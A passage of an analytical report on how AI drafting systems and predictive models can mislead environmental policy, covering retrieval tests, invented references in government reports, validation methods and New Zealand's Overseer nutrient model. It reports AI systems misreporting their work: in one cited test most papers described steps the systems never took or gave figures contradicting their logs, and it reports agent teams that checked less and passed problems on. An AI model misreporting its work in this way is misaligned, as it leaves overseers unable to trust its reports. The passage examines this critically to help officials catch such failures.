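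The researchers compared several ways of finding documents. A keyword search looks for shared words, so a search for "tree survival" can miss a study of "seedling mortality". A search by meaning converts each text into a list of numbers, arranged so that similar texts get similar numbers, and returns the closest matches. The combined method took five documents from each search and used a small language model to pick the best two. The table gives the results for GPT-4o, the most accurate of the ten models:

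| Documents supplied to GPT-4o | Search found the right document | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 69.8% |
| Two, by keyword search | 61.8% | 83.2% |
| Two, by search for meaning | 75.2% | 86.1% |
| Two, by the combined method | 83.2% | 90.2% |
| The right one and an irrelevant one | Supplied | 94.4% |
| The right one alone | Supplied | 95.3% |

With the combined method, GPT-4o got about 10 questions in 100 wrong. It would have missed about 5 of those even if given the right document, so better searching could remove roughly half the errors.

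The table also shows that GPT-4o answered 90.2 per cent of questions correctly, although the search found the right document for only 83.2 per cent. So for at least 7 questions in 100, the model answered correctly without receiving the document that the question came from. With keyword search, the figure is at least 21 in 100. Iyer and colleagues suggest that related documents often contain overlapping messages, and the model also knew some answers from training. An official who checked only the answers would not notice if the cited pages did not contain the claims.

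The researchers compared the models with six of the people who compile the database, using 45 questions that reviewers had checked for clarity. The experts averaged 94.8 per cent and took a median of about 2 minutes 20 seconds per question. GPT-4o scored 97.8 per cent with the combined search, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only one of the ten models, the smallest version of Llama, did significantly worse than the experts.

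This result is strong, but the task was narrow. Each question had four options, and another language model had written it from a document in the database, so an answer always existed. A minister's question comes without options and may have no answer. The database lists 3,890 conservation actions, about 1,640 of which no study has tested. Iyer and colleagues did not test open-ended answers, and they warn that general models used without a carefully designed search are likely to misinform decision-makers.

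Government documents are longer than the database's summaries, so a language model may not be given the part it needs. *Mapping and Comparing Climate Equity Policy Practices Using RAG LLM-Based Semantic Analysis* (Choi, 2026) used a language model to compare the climate plans of large US cities. The software cut each plan into passages of 1,000 words, overlapping by 200, and gave the model five passages at a time. The model had to answer from those passages alone and cite the document and page. A reader can check such a citation in a minute. But if a sixth passage contains an exemption that changes the answer, the model's answer will be wrong and its citation will still look sound.

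A missing document is hard to notice because the advice can read correctly without it. The log can at least record the search terms and the documents that the system found but did not use. An official can also choose a few studies that any competent search should find and check whether the system found them. Developers do this on a larger scale by comparing a system's results with those of an earlier review done by people. *AI-assisted Living Evidence Databases for Conservation Science* describes a system that found 97 per cent of the studies in a large manual review, along with relevant ones that the reviewers had missed. The 3 per cent that the system missed could still matter if they were the studies that reported harm.

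### Whose evidence the model draws on

The first large tests of chatbots on ecological restoration did not use retrieval. In 2023, researchers asked ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5, 30 questions 1,000 times each. Two-thirds of the sources behind its answers came from the United States, Europe, Canada or Australia, and only 7 per cent of the evidence came from low- and lower-middle-income countries. Indigenous and community organisations made up 2 per cent of the organisations mentioned. The answers never mentioned almost a quarter of the 81 countries with official restoration pledges. Trees made up nearly 92 per cent of all mentions of plant types, and savannas made up 0.3 per cent of mentions of ecosystems. The researchers also checked 150 of the experts ChatGPT named, and 57 had the wrong name or affiliation or did not work on restoration.

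A follow-up compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-4, using 20,000 answers from each. GPT-4 named real experts more reliably and mentioned 33 more countries. The share of named experts based in the United States fell from 73 to 57 per cent, but high- and upper-middle-income countries still accounted for at least 88 per cent of country mentions. GPT-4's answers were nearly as skewed as GPT-3.5's, so a department can't assume that a more accurate model also draws on a fairer range of evidence.

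Both models are now obsolete, so these percentages are not a reliable guide to how a current one performs. When a model uses retrieval, the balance of sources depends mainly on the database and the search. If most of the planting trials in the database took place in temperate countries, the model will find those first, and a briefing for a dry region may cite a genuine study but give a survival rate from a wet region that is wrong for the site.

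Language models could reduce this bias as well as reproduce it. Mammides, Gu and colleagues note in *Emerging Applications of Large Language Models in Ecology and Conservation Science* that local journals often publish important conservation findings, and that language models generally translate better than earlier software. A system told to search in Hindi and Spanish could find trials that an English-speaking analyst would miss. An initiative led by the United Nations, UNESCO and Brazil issued guidance on AI and climate information at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026. Wright (2026) reports in *New initiative targets AI and reliable climate change information* that one aim is for people everywhere to be able to get credible information from AI.

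Officials can easily spot this failure if the log records where each study took place. They can count the studies from each country and ask, for example, why a planting plan for the Himalayas relies on eleven trials in Oregon and none in India.

### Running the models and maps

Language models can already query scientific databases for people who don't know how. Mammides and colleagues describe a chatbot built on GPT-4 that lets users search a large collection of digitised museum specimens in ordinary words. In the same way, a drafting system could turn the minister's question into inputs for the survival model and the optimiser.

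The most dangerous errors at this step produce plausible results. Suppose the language model treats the invented region's CO₂ figures as tonnes of carbon and multiplies them by 3.67 before passing them to the optimiser. Using the survival rates from earlier, the optimiser would recommend all 2,000 hectares at the town edge and about 230 in the valley, for just under £1 million a year. The correct plan needs 7,430 hectares and costs £4.10 million. The wrong plan would remove about 10,900 tonnes instead of 40,000, but the briefing would show the target being met at a quarter of the budget. Because the optimiser would have worked correctly, the mistake would be visible only in its input file, which gives 29.4 tonnes per valley hectare instead of 8.

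Recent models still make errors when they extract numbers from files. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes a test that uses real spreadsheets and reports. One task is to calculate what California's Medicaid health programme spent on medical transport. GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models available, answered 62.5 per cent of the questions correctly on all five attempts. A department can therefore catch some errors by running the same request five times and checking any figure that changes, but this will not reveal a mistake that the model makes every time.

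A model may also report work it never did. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine AI systems 15 open scientific problems in fields such as plasma physics and materials science, according to Inc. Russia. The systems had powerful computers, internet access and no time limit. About 114 of the 135 resulting papers failed an integrity check. Most often, the papers described steps the system had not carried out, and some gave figures that did not match its logs. In 21 cases the system had narrowed the problem without disclosing it.

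The exact count may be off, because GPT-6 Astra was both the judge and the best performer, with 11 clean papers out of 15, and human scientists agreed with its verdicts on scientific quality only about two-thirds of the time. But the most serious fault is one of the easiest to confirm, since anyone can compare a number in a paper with the number in a log. If the briefing for the invented region reports the result of a drought simulation and the log contains no such run, the official should reject the briefing.

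### Weighing the evidence

Once the system has its documents, it has to weight each one. KPMG's *Piloting AI in Climate Change Evaluations* (2026), a pilot for four international climate funds, used a language model to read 191 evaluations of forestry projects. The model tagged every passage that assessed a project against criteria such as relevance, effectiveness and the likely durability of its results, and marked each passage positive or negative. It produced 11,564 findings, about 82 per cent of them positive. The positive share ranged from 96 per cent for relevance to 66 per cent for durability.

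The figure does not show that four out of five forestry projects work. Long evaluations contribute more findings than short ones, and internal reports count as much as independent ones. The coding rules also mark a project as positive if it has achieved its long-term impact or is likely to, so a forecast counts as much as a result. KPMG says that the evidence cannot be weighted equally, and it abandoned a plan to compare types of project because the data were not comparable.

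The pilot also showed that the model could not reliably count how often each kind of finding occurred, which matters for any briefing with numbers in it. KPMG had expected the model to produce the final synthesis, but the team had to add a step in which the model assigned each finding to a category, and then calculated the totals in Excel. This division of work is sensible because an auditor can check the category of any passage and repeat the sum. The funds have not published the team's separate note on the pilot's lessons, so outsiders cannot tell how often the model chose the wrong category.

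Medicine has more experience with this problem. *Accelerating clinical evidence synthesis with large language models* reports that when models summarise several studies, they often repeat the findings and omit crucial details. In tree planting, one such detail is how long after planting the trees were counted. If one trial reports 90 per cent survival after one year and another reports 60 per cent after ten, a summary might average them to 75, even though the two results don't conflict. *Epistemic and ethical limits of large language models in evidence-based medicine* describes systems that make the model fill in a template for each study and apply fixed checks to the study's methods. A template for planting trials would ask for the species, the climate, the years since planting and what the researchers compared the site with.

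If the system goes straight from documents to a conclusion, there is almost no sign when it has weighed the evidence badly. With the completed templates, an official can see that the 70 per cent survival rate for the valley rests on two trials, one of which ended after eighteen months.

### Revising the draft with simulated stakeholders

Some researchers have a language model criticise its own draft from several points of view. RAND's *Could AI Help Improve How Public Policy Is Made?* (2025) describes a small experiment on a strategy for reducing violent crime. The researchers described a set of stakeholders in the prompt. The model assessed the draft from each stakeholder's position, suggested changes, accepted those that improved the overall result, and repeated the process. The method borrows from optimisation software that improves a plan in small steps.

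In RAND's *The Well-Tempered AI Assistant for Policy Processes* (2025), the final draft was much more detailed and closer to the evidence than one produced by simply asking for a strategy. The paper describes the work as a first step and a "very small-scale pilot effort", and says such drafts are suitable only for starting a discussion among people.

The main weakness is that the same model is used to write the draft, simulate the critics and judge whether the draft has improved. If the model is wrong about dairy farmers, its simulated dairy farmer will probably be wrong in the same way. The exercise can still raise a point that everybody had forgotten. In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) used simulated voices for absent groups in a 19-person student assembly on campus sustainability. Participants found that the voices sparked new discussions, though this does not make them a substitute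 for the people they represent. In the invented region, a simulated valley farmer might point out that a tenant needs the landlord's consent to plant. But if that simulated farmer accepts £610 a hectare, the department has learned nothing about what real farmers will accept. The briefing has to label such comments as generated, or a later reader may mistake them for consultation responses.

### Writing, and references that do not exist

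*A two-stage RAG-LLM pipeline for roadmapping neuroscience research in operational environments* describes errors a model can make when it summarizes the literature. It may cite a study that does not exist, the error that has caused the most public embarrassment. It may also credit a finding to the wrong study, or write a summary that reflects its training more than the documents it retrieved.

In July 2025, the Australian government published a report by the consultancy Deloitte on the computer system that penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The contract was worth about A$440,000. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited a book by one of his colleagues, a professor of constitutional law, on a subject outside her field. That book and several other works in the references did not exist, and the report contained an invented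 quotation from a court judgment. In a corrected version published in October, Deloitte disclosed that it had used GPT-4o. It agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee.

The department said that the substance of the report and its recommendations had not changed. But Rudge pointed out that in places the new version replaced one invented reference with several real ones, which suggested that the original claim had never been based on a particular source. Someone should ask what a recommendation was based on if it stays the same after its evidence is removed.

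A similar case occurred the same year in the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, whose ten-year education plan contained at least 15 references to works that journalists could not trace. One reference, to a 2008 film, was identical to a made-up example in a university's guide to writing references. Many people suspected AI, although a careless person could also have copied the example. In both cases, anyone who looked up the references could have found the errors, but the governments published without checking them.

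An environment department faces the same risk whenever it commissions a planting strategy with two hundred references. Software can check whether each cited work exists and whether the drafting system opened it. A person still has to read the cited page to check that it supports the claim, and can start with the references for the planting area and the payment. A legal benchmark described by IBTimes UK gives a score of zero on its main measure to any work with a material factual error, such as an invented citation, however good the rest is. Contracts for advice could include a similar rule. A faulty reference does not necessarily make the government's decision unlawful.

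### What the strongest models still get wrong

Invented references may become a smaller part of the problem. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a review of Anthropic's newest model, argues that the model's gaps are no longer about simple errors or hallucinations. In one trial, the model read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to find park and water projects before they went out to tender. A drafting system has to do similar searching. The review is one user's impression, but it is consistent with tests that find weaknesses of judgement rather than simple errors.

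In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 per cent on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In a second round in November, none of the six models met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of general benchmarks. A department should therefore test models on its own kind of work before choosing one.

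On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempt and had trouble identifying the most important findings. A briefing with these faults could have correct references and sums but still recommend the obvious plan, with the finding that should have changed it left in an annex. The models also rated their own output above better work by people, which is a reason not to let a model approve its own draft. Scores are rising quickly, so a department that tested a model in the spring should retest it before relying on the result in the autumn.

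Adding more models does not necessarily provide the missing check. Drafting systems often divide the work between several agents (language models that carry out tasks on their own), so that one searches, another runs the optimiser and a third writes. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan et al., 2026) compared such teams with single agents on software and consulting tasks and found that the teams could act less safely. Much of the gap came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored a problem or passed it on.

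Naming one agent as safety lead reliably helped, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification. Letting the agents discuss the work in a group chat or criticise each other did not. In a planting system, the agent that writes the briefing might rely on the search agent to check the date of the soil map, while the search agent relies on the optimiser to reject an old one. The developers can prevent this by assigning one agent to check dates, units and sources, and by logging what it checked. The official still has to read that log, because the agent can also check badly.

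### The record a drafting system should leave

Most of these failures are easy to find with the right record and very hard to find without it. The software that runs the tools has to create that record automatically. A language model asked afterwards how it reached its recommendation will write a plausible account, and the Carnegie Mellon test found accounts that contradicted the logs. For the invented region, a summary of the record might read (the source details are invented, like the region):

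> Of the 64 sources found, 19 were opened and 8 are cited, each with its date, country and page. The valley survival rate comes from two trials, one of which lasted 18 months. No trial covers the town edge. The plan assumes that 80 per cent of trees survive there, a figure that the language model supplied and no source supports. The plan also leaves out emissions from food grown elsewhere, although the commission says to subtract them. The survival model was run once and the optimiser nine times, and the input and output files were saved. The briefing uses run 7. Nobody has simulated a drought. The rejected options were 7,270 hectares for £4.00 million, with a one in three chance of meeting the target, and all 8,000 hectares for £4.44 million, with a 91 per cent chance.

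The entry on assumptions is the most useful part of this example because it identifies a figure with no source and a condition of the commission that the system dropped. The minister may accept both, but somebody now has to decide that openly. The list of rejected options lets the minister choose just as openly between cost and the chance of success.

The full record will be too long to read, because nine optimiser runs over thousands of parcels produce so many files. An official with an hour could trace the three or four figures that determine the decision from the briefing back to their source page or file, then open a few other references at random. If any of those figures has no source in the record, the draft should go back.

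## Testing a recommendation before it is adopted

A complete record lets an official trace each figure to its source, but a figure with a good source can still be wrong, so somebody has to test the advice before a minister adopts it. It makes sense to run the checks that take days before those that take years.

### Reproducing the result

The official first asks someone outside the original team to run the same software on the same data. For the invented region, the result should again be 2,000 hectares at the town edge and 5,430 in the valley. If it isn't, somebody may have used an older soil map, changed a setting by hand or lost a file. Genetic algorithms and other methods that use randomness give a slightly different plan each time, so their developers have to state how much variation to expect.

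Rerunning the software also repeats any mistake in it. In a stricter test, a second team writes its own program from the published description. *The Need for a Systematic and Iterated Comparison of Different Policy Models* (Bithell, Chattoe-Brown and Edmonds, 2021) argues that a policy model is not reliable until someone has independently replicated it. Replication is expensive for a single planting scheme, but reasonable for a model that will be used to set payments across a country for years.

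### Testing on whole regions

Developers usually test a model by hiding some of the data, fitting the model to the rest and comparing its predictions with the hidden part. Hiding sites at random makes the test too easy, because a hidden plot on a hillside will often have neighbours in the training data with the same soil, rain and grazing. The model can score well by matching the plot to its neighbours, which won't help in a valley with no plots. Statisticians call this resemblance between nearby places spatial autocorrelation.

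The remedy is to test the model on whole regions that developers left out when fitting it. In a country with ten districts, they fit the model to nine, test its predictions on the tenth, and repeat until they have left out each district once.

In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) measured how much a model's test score depends on the choice of test plots. They modelled the mass of forest above ground in central Africa, following the methods of earlier large-scale maps. When they tested the model on randomly chosen plots, it appeared to explain more than half of the variation. When they kept the test plots well away from the training plots, it explained almost none. Ploton and colleagues think that testing too close to the training plots is why large-scale forest maps can disagree strongly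 even though each has good test scores.

Hiding regions can also mislead. Wadoux and colleagues (2021) argue that this is the wrong way to measure a map's accuracy. If a country's plots are spread evenly, most places on the map are closer to a plot than the middle of a hidden region is to the remaining plots, so the test makes the map look worse than it is. They prefer to check the map against a fresh random sample of sites.

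The right test depends on where the department will use the tool. If the department plans to plant in districts with no trial plots, it needs the tool's score on districts hidden during training. If it plants only in districts that the training data cover well, a fresh random sample is better. Developers should report how far the proposed sites are from the nearest training plot, so that the official can tell which case applies.

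Neither test checks how well a model predicts under a future climate, because a hidden district still has today's climate. Developers can fit a model to old records and see whether it predicts later ones, but they seldom do. *The predictive performance of process-explicit range change models remains largely untested* reviews models that forecast where species will live by simulating processes such as breeding and dispersal. It found that researchers had tested only 9 of 29 model types to see whether this extra detail improved forecasts over time. It found no tests of how well the models transfer to new settings.

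### Reading an accuracy figure

Even after a fair test, a single accuracy figure can mislead. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 candidate sites are suitable and that a tool is right 87 per cent of the time on both suitable and unsuitable sites. (WhereToPlant's developers report the same overall accuracy.) The tool recommends 261 of the 300 suitable sites, but it also recommends 13 per cent of the 700 unsuitable ones, which is 91 sites. Of the 352 sites it recommends, 26 per cent are unsuitable.

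The result changes with the share of land that is suitable, even though the tool stays the same:

| Suitable sites per 1,000 | Good sites recommended | Bad sites recommended | Share of recommended sites that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 87 | 117 | 57% |
| 300 | 261 | 91 | 26% |
| 600 | 522 | 52 | 9% |

A tool that works well in a district with plenty of good land may recommend mostly bad sites in a district where good land is scarce. Overall accuracy can also make a useless tool look good. If 300 of every 1,000 sites are good, a tool that rejects every site will be right 70 per cent of the time.

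An official should instead ask what share of recommended sites are bad and what share of good sites the tool rejects. Whether it is acceptable for 26 per cent of recommended sites to be bad depends on how the department uses the recommendations. If it sends a surveyor to every recommended site, some trips will be wasted. If it pays landowners based on the score, it may pay for 91 failed woods.

### Changing the assumptions

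Sensitivity analysis means changing a model's inputs and recording how far the recommendation moves. It shows which assumptions most need better data. In the invented region, three modest changes have these effects on the area needed to remove 40,000 tonnes of CO₂ a year:

| Change | Area needed |
|---|---|
| None | 7,430 ha |
| 70% of trees survive at the town edge, not 80% | 7,640 ha |
| Each surviving valley hectare removes 7.5 tonnes, not 8 | 7,790 ha |
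| 65% of trees survive in the valley, not 70% | 7,850 ha |
| All three together | 8,480 ha |

Only 8,000 hectares are available. An analyst who changed one assumption at a time would conclude that the target could be met, and would miss that it is out of reach if three inputs are each slightly worse than assumed. The analyst therefore has to vary the inputs together as well as separately. This can take thousands of runs, so an emulator is useful here too if the model is slow.

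Sensitivity analysis can only vary what the model contains, so if the survival model leaves out deer, rerunning it will not reveal that deer eat the saplings.

### Comparing rival models

A model built by other people may include what the first one left out. For example, global maps of land for new forest overlap very little, which checking a single map would not reveal. But a disagreement does not show which model is wrong, and two models may agree only because their developers used the same data.

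The rival can be simple. Wilson and colleagues (2021) review six ways of evaluating the large models behind climate policy, including comparing complex models with simple ones. For tree planting, the rival might be the rule "plant where trees on similar land nearby have survived". The department has little reason to buy an adviser that cannot beat this rule in a hidden district.

### Asking local foresters

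Foresters know things that aren't in any dataset. They may know that the track to a site washes out every spring, that villagers graze goats there, or that a field mapped as pasture is now an orchard.

The official should ask the foresters for their judgment before they see the AI adviser's scores, because people tend to defer to a machine's answer. One way is to mix 40 recommended sites with 40 rejected ones, hide the scores, and have the foresters rate all 80. Someone then visits the sites where the foresters and the adviser disagree.

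Foresters also make mistakes. The forest department in Himachal Pradesh spent much of its planting money on land that already had plenty of trees. Foresters' experience of the local climate is also a weaker guide to how a species will grow in 2060 than to how it grows now.

### Running a pilot with a comparison group

A pilot tests the advice by planting trees. It needs a comparison group, because a 70 per cent survival rate may be due to a wet year. The department could randomly assign half of its local offices to choose sites with the adviser, let the rest choose as usual, and compare survival after three years.

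The same design works for payments. The department offers £620 per hectare in half of the parishes, chosen at random, and measures how many more hectares owners plant there than in the other half. A pilot like this could have revealed Chile's largest waste, which was paying owners who would have planted anyway, because such owners would have planted in both groups of parishes.

Small pilots often miss real improvements. If each plot either survives or fails, a standard formula gives the number of plots needed in each group:

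n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the survival rates with and without the adviser. The factor 7.84 gives the pilot an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. Each group needs about 350 plots if the adviser raises survival from 60 to 70 per cent, but only 90 if it raises survival from 50 to 70 per cent. A pilot with 20 plots in each group would probably miss both improvements. A real pilot needs more plots than the formula gives, because plots under the same office or affected by the same drought tend to fail together.

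A three-year pilot can't show how the trees will cope with a drought in year 30, and small scattered plots can't show how a whole forest will affect a river. Effects on water can take especially long to appear. According to Mondaq's *Rules about discharges*, New Zealand's Environment Court concluded in 2026 that nobody could show statistically within 10 years how far new farming rules for the Waikato region had reduced harm to the water, and that doing so might take 20 years or longer.

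### How a fertiliser tool came to set limits

New Zealand also has the best-documented case of a government relying on a model before anyone had fully tested it. Overseer estimates how much nitrogen and other nutrients leave a farm. It is older than today's AI systems, but it is a predictive model fitted to past experiments. Councils used its estimates in decisions about other people's land, as a government might use advice from an AI.

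The Overseer model grew out of government advice on fertiliser in the 1980s. Farmers enter their livestock, crops and fertiliser, and the model calculates where the nutrients go. This is also useful to regional councils, which have to limit the pollution of rivers and lakes but cannot measure what leaks from each farm. A device that catches water draining through the soil can cost NZ$5,000 to NZ$10,000, and it covers a tiny part of one field. In 2005, Waikato's council proposed using the model for rules around Lake Taupō, and Horizons, the council for Manawatū-Whanganui, used it more widely from 2007. RNZ (2018) reported that six councils had attached legal consequences to the amount of nitrogen a farm lost.

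The risk became obvious in 2012, when a new version of the software came out. It reduced the share of farmers Horizons expected to be able to meet its nitrogen limits from about 80 per cent to about 20 per cent, even though the farms had not changed.

Simon Upton, the Parliamentary Commissioner for the Environment, investigated. The result was the Parliamentary Commissioner for the Environment's *Overseer and regulatory oversight* (2018), which Otago Regional Council (2019) reprinted for its policy committee. New Zealand had no guidance on judging such models, so Upton borrowed a list of 12 criteria from the US Environmental Protection Agency. He found large gaps:

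- Scientists had reviewed parts of Overseer but never the whole model.
- Nobody had carried out a formal analysis of its sensitivity or uncertainty.
- The owners had never made the source code public.
- There were too few field measurements of nitrogen loss both to fit the model and to test it independently.

The measurements used to fit the pasture model in 2012 came mainly from Waikato and Southland, mostly from dairy farms, and from places with 600 to 1,200 millimetres of rain a year. Councils also applied the model to wetter land, thin stony soils and vegetable farms. Testing the model on regions left out of the fitting might have exposed the problem, but the data for such tests did not exist. Researchers later measured nitrogen losses on two dairy farms near Lake Rotorua because information was lacking for places with more than 2,000 millimetres of rain a year (*N leaching from two high-rainfall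 farms in the BOP* (2020)).

Upton recommended a full independent evaluation of Overseer, and the government appointed a panel of eight experts to review the model. He did not ask councils to stop using it, because they would then have needed less precise tools.

The Science Advisory Panel's *Overseer whole-model review*, published in August 2021, was harsher than Upton's report. The panel had no confidence that the model could show whether a change in farming raised or lowered nutrient losses, let alone by how much. Overseer used weather averaged over 30 years, so it could not represent the storms that wash out a lot of nitrogen. It treated the soil as a single layer, left out nitrogen that runs off the surface, and did not always account for all the nitrogen in its calculations.

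The panel chose not to compare the model's estimates with field measurements, arguing that such a comparison is useful only if the model's structure is sound. Its findings were strong reasons to distrust the estimates, but they did not show how large the errors were, since even a crude model can sometimes predict well.

Ministers accepted that the Overseer model did not give reliable results across all its uses, but they could not simply withdraw it because existing plans and permits required it. The Ministry for the Environment and Ministry for Primary Industries' *Government response to the findings of the Overseer peer review report* (2021) promised to keep supporting the model and told councils to use other evidence as well, especially when enforcing limits. It set out four options: an index of risk, a rebuilt Overseer, direct controls on farming practices, or a new approach. It also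 warned that some farmers might take the chance to farm more intensively in the meantime.

The rebuilding began in December 2021. *Overseer Model Science Review and the Development Program* (Bruwer, 2024) gives the account of Overseer Ltd, which manages the model. Replacing the 30-year averages with daily weather made no statistically significant difference to long-term results. Dividing the soil into layers changed the results most on poorly drained land, but the old and new versions were similarly close to the field data. The panel was right that deep-rooted plants can take up significantly more nitrogen than the model had allowed, and the company added a deeper soil layer. In 2022 it published a sensitivity analysis, in which soil type and rainfall affected the results most.

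The company also compared the model with field experiments. On a published scale for such models, the fit was "very good" for pasture and "satisfactory" to "good" for crops. This evidence, which the panel's review lacked, suggests that some of the structural faults matter less than the panel feared. But Tavernet assessed the pasture results using experiments on single paddocks, while councils set limits for whole farms.

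The Ministry for the Environment's *Overseer model redevelopment review guide 2024* still tells councils not to use the model's outputs as absolute numbers, although the Ministry for Primary Industries' *History and ownership of Overseer* describes the rebuilding as complete and reports that its technical advisers have more confidence in the model.

The legal position was still changing in 2026. Revised rules in the Horizons region would have required many farms to cut nitrogen losses by at least 20 per cent from their 2012 level. Federated Farmers (2026), the farmers' lobby, objected that many farms had new owners who had no access to the records needed to calculate the 2012 level. The lobby also blamed a software update for making 167 dairy farms non-compliant, though it dates the update to 2015 and Upton dates the problem to 2012.

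In August the government announced that the prescribed reductions would no longer apply, although farmers must still make environmental improvements. It cited a coming reform of planning law, not the accuracy of the model (New Zealand Government's *Certainty for Waikato and Manawatū-Whanganui farmers* (2026)). In Waikato, the Environment Court had ruled in June that high-risk farms must include an Overseer file in their farm plans. It found the model unsuitable for vegetable growers and gave them a risk scorecard instead, according to a critical column in infonews.co.nz's *Agsafe Weekly Rural Report* (2026). The government intends to stop the stricter Waikato rules from applying during the reform.

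### Why good advice can make a bad limit

The research institute NIWA agreed with the panel that Overseer was unsuitable for setting limits or proving compliance, but thought it might still be useful for farm planning (AgScience's *How can we better monitor farm nutrients and pollution?*). An invented farm shows how both can be true. It loses 50 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare a year, and a new way of feeding its cows would cut this to 40. A model that reads 25 per cent too high puts the losses at 62.5 and 50. The farmer still learns that the new method cuts losses by a fifth. But if the council's limit is 45, the model wrongly shows the improved farm in breach.

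Errors of this size are plausible. In a two-year experiment with beetroot and pak choi, Overseer's estimates rose and fell closely with measured nitrate losses, but were on average 16 per cent too high in one year and 44 per cent too high in the next.

The comparison between the two feeding methods is valid only if the error is about the same for both. Upton thought comparisons on the same land were more reliable than absolute figures, but the panel disagreed. If a new method works mainly by preventing losses in storms, a model based on average weather may misjudge it.

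A limit also changes who suffers from an error. Farmers who follow a model's fertiliser advice take the risk themselves and can ignore advice that looks wrong, but they can't ignore a limit. A limit also gives them a reason to manipulate the inputs. They could report soil-moisture sensors that do not exist, or include land in another catchment to lower the farm's average. Upton's investigators heard many stories of deliberate manipulation but found no data on how common it was.

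Councils found ways to rely less on the model's exact figures. In 2016 Canterbury stopped using the model to decide which farms needed a permit and used the area under irrigation and winter grazing instead. Bay of Plenty mainly checks whether farmers have carried out the actions they promised. When the software changes, the council there adjusts each farm's nitrogen allowance to keep that farm's share the same.

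A department can likewise use the scores for planting sites to decide where to send a surveyor, then base the grant on what the surveyor finds. If a grant rule refers to a score, it should specify the version of the software and what happens to existing applicants when the developers update it.

### Who should run the tests

Developers can run the early tests most easily because they have the code and the data, but they also have a reason to prefer the random hold-out to the harder regional one. Overseer Ltd published its sensitivity analysis only after Upton and the panel had both criticised the model.

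A ministry knows what decision depends on the answer, but it may already be committed to the scheme. New Zealand's Ministry for Primary Industries owned a third of the rights to Overseer and was one of the two ministries that commissioned the review of it. The ministries did involve the prime minister's chief science adviser in choosing the panel (Ministry for Primary Industries' *Overseer review*).

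An independent body has less to lose from a bad result, but it can't do much without access to the model. Upton could not evaluate Overseer fully because parts of it were secret. In 2016, scientists who compared its crop results with another model's could not explain the differences because they could not see the code. The owners gave the panel confidential material, which allowed it to examine the model's structure in detail.

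Independent reviewers are more useful early on. In the United States, the team modelling the Chesapeake Bay river basin asked for an outside review while it was still refining a new version for a 2017 assessment. Easton and colleagues (2017) report that the reviewers were impressed and concentrated on longer-term suggestions. Outside scientists have also reviewed AERIUS, the Dutch nitrogen model.

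The developer of an AI adviser should run the first tests and publish the results. The ministry is best placed to organise the foresters and the pilot. An independent body should then repeat the tests on hidden regions and with changed assumptions, and publish its findings with the developer's reply. The ministry must secure access to the code and data in the purchase contract, because it will have less bargaining power once it has bought the system.

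### Testing when action is urgent

One objection to such testing is that it takes time, and trees planted later store less carbon by any given date. The panel reported more than two and a half years after Upton asked for a review, and rebuilding Overseer took until 2023. Farms kept losing nitrogen throughout. In the invented region, waiting three years for a pilot before planting anything would mean 120,000 tonnes less CO₂ removed.

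Most of the tests are quick if the code and data are available. Only the pilot has to take years, and the government can plant some of the land while it runs. The cheapest plan for the invented region uses all 2,000 hectares of the town edge as long as at least 65 per cent of the trees there survive. The department could therefore plant the town edge now and run the pilot on 700 one-hectare plots in the valley. Together they would cost £1.26 million a year instead of £4.10 million.

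The other 4,730 hectares of valley would wait for the results. That delay would still forgo about 79,000 tonnes over three years, but the department would avoid committing £2.84 million a year to land where no plan can reach the target if only 60 per cent of trees survive. It should announce in advance the survival rate that will release the rest of the money, or ministers will be tempted to call any result a success.

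Adopting a recommendation in stages makes less sense when even the first step is hard to undo, as with draining and planting deep peat. In such cases the tests should come first. Where the harm is already happening, a government can act without waiting for a model. For example, New Zealand's councils can require farmers to keep livestock out of streams, and an inspector can check compliance by looking at the fence.

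## Giving reasons and assigning responsibility

A recommendation that has passed its tests can still be wrong, and the people it affects can ask why the government adopted it. The best evidence of what happens when officials cannot answer comes from AERIUS, the Dutch software that calculates nitrogen deposition for permits. AERIUS isn't AI in the usual sense, because it uses fixed physical formulas and does not learn from data. But one of its figures could largely settle an official decision, and Dutch courts have examined in detail what the government owes the people affected.

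### From a cowshed to a permit

Livestock farms give off ammonia, and engines give off nitrogen oxides. Both drift through the air and settle on land, where the extra nitrogen acidifies the soil and changes which plants grow. Each type of protected habitat has a critical deposition value, the amount of nitrogen above which it is at risk of damage.

An applicant enters the planned nitrogen sources, such as a new cowshed, into the AERIUS Calculator module. It estimates how much of their nitrogen will land on each one-hectare hexagon of protected land, in moles per hectare per year (a mole of nitrogen weighs 14 grams). A second module, AERIUS Monitor, estimates the total from all sources. *AERIUS*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, states that the responsible authority still decides whether to grant permission.

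From July 2015 the government used these figures to run a national nitrogen programme, with rules that depended on the amount a project would add:

| Nitrogen added per hectare per year | What the applicant had to do |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.05 moles (0.7 grams) | Nothing |
| 0.05 to 1 mole (14 grams) | Notify the authorities, in most cases |
| More than 1 mole | Apply for a permit |

Ministers expected total deposition to fall over the following years and allocated part of the expected fall to new projects in advance. By the end of 2016, the authorities had received 3,103 notifications and 4,299 permit applications.

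### What the 2017 ruling required

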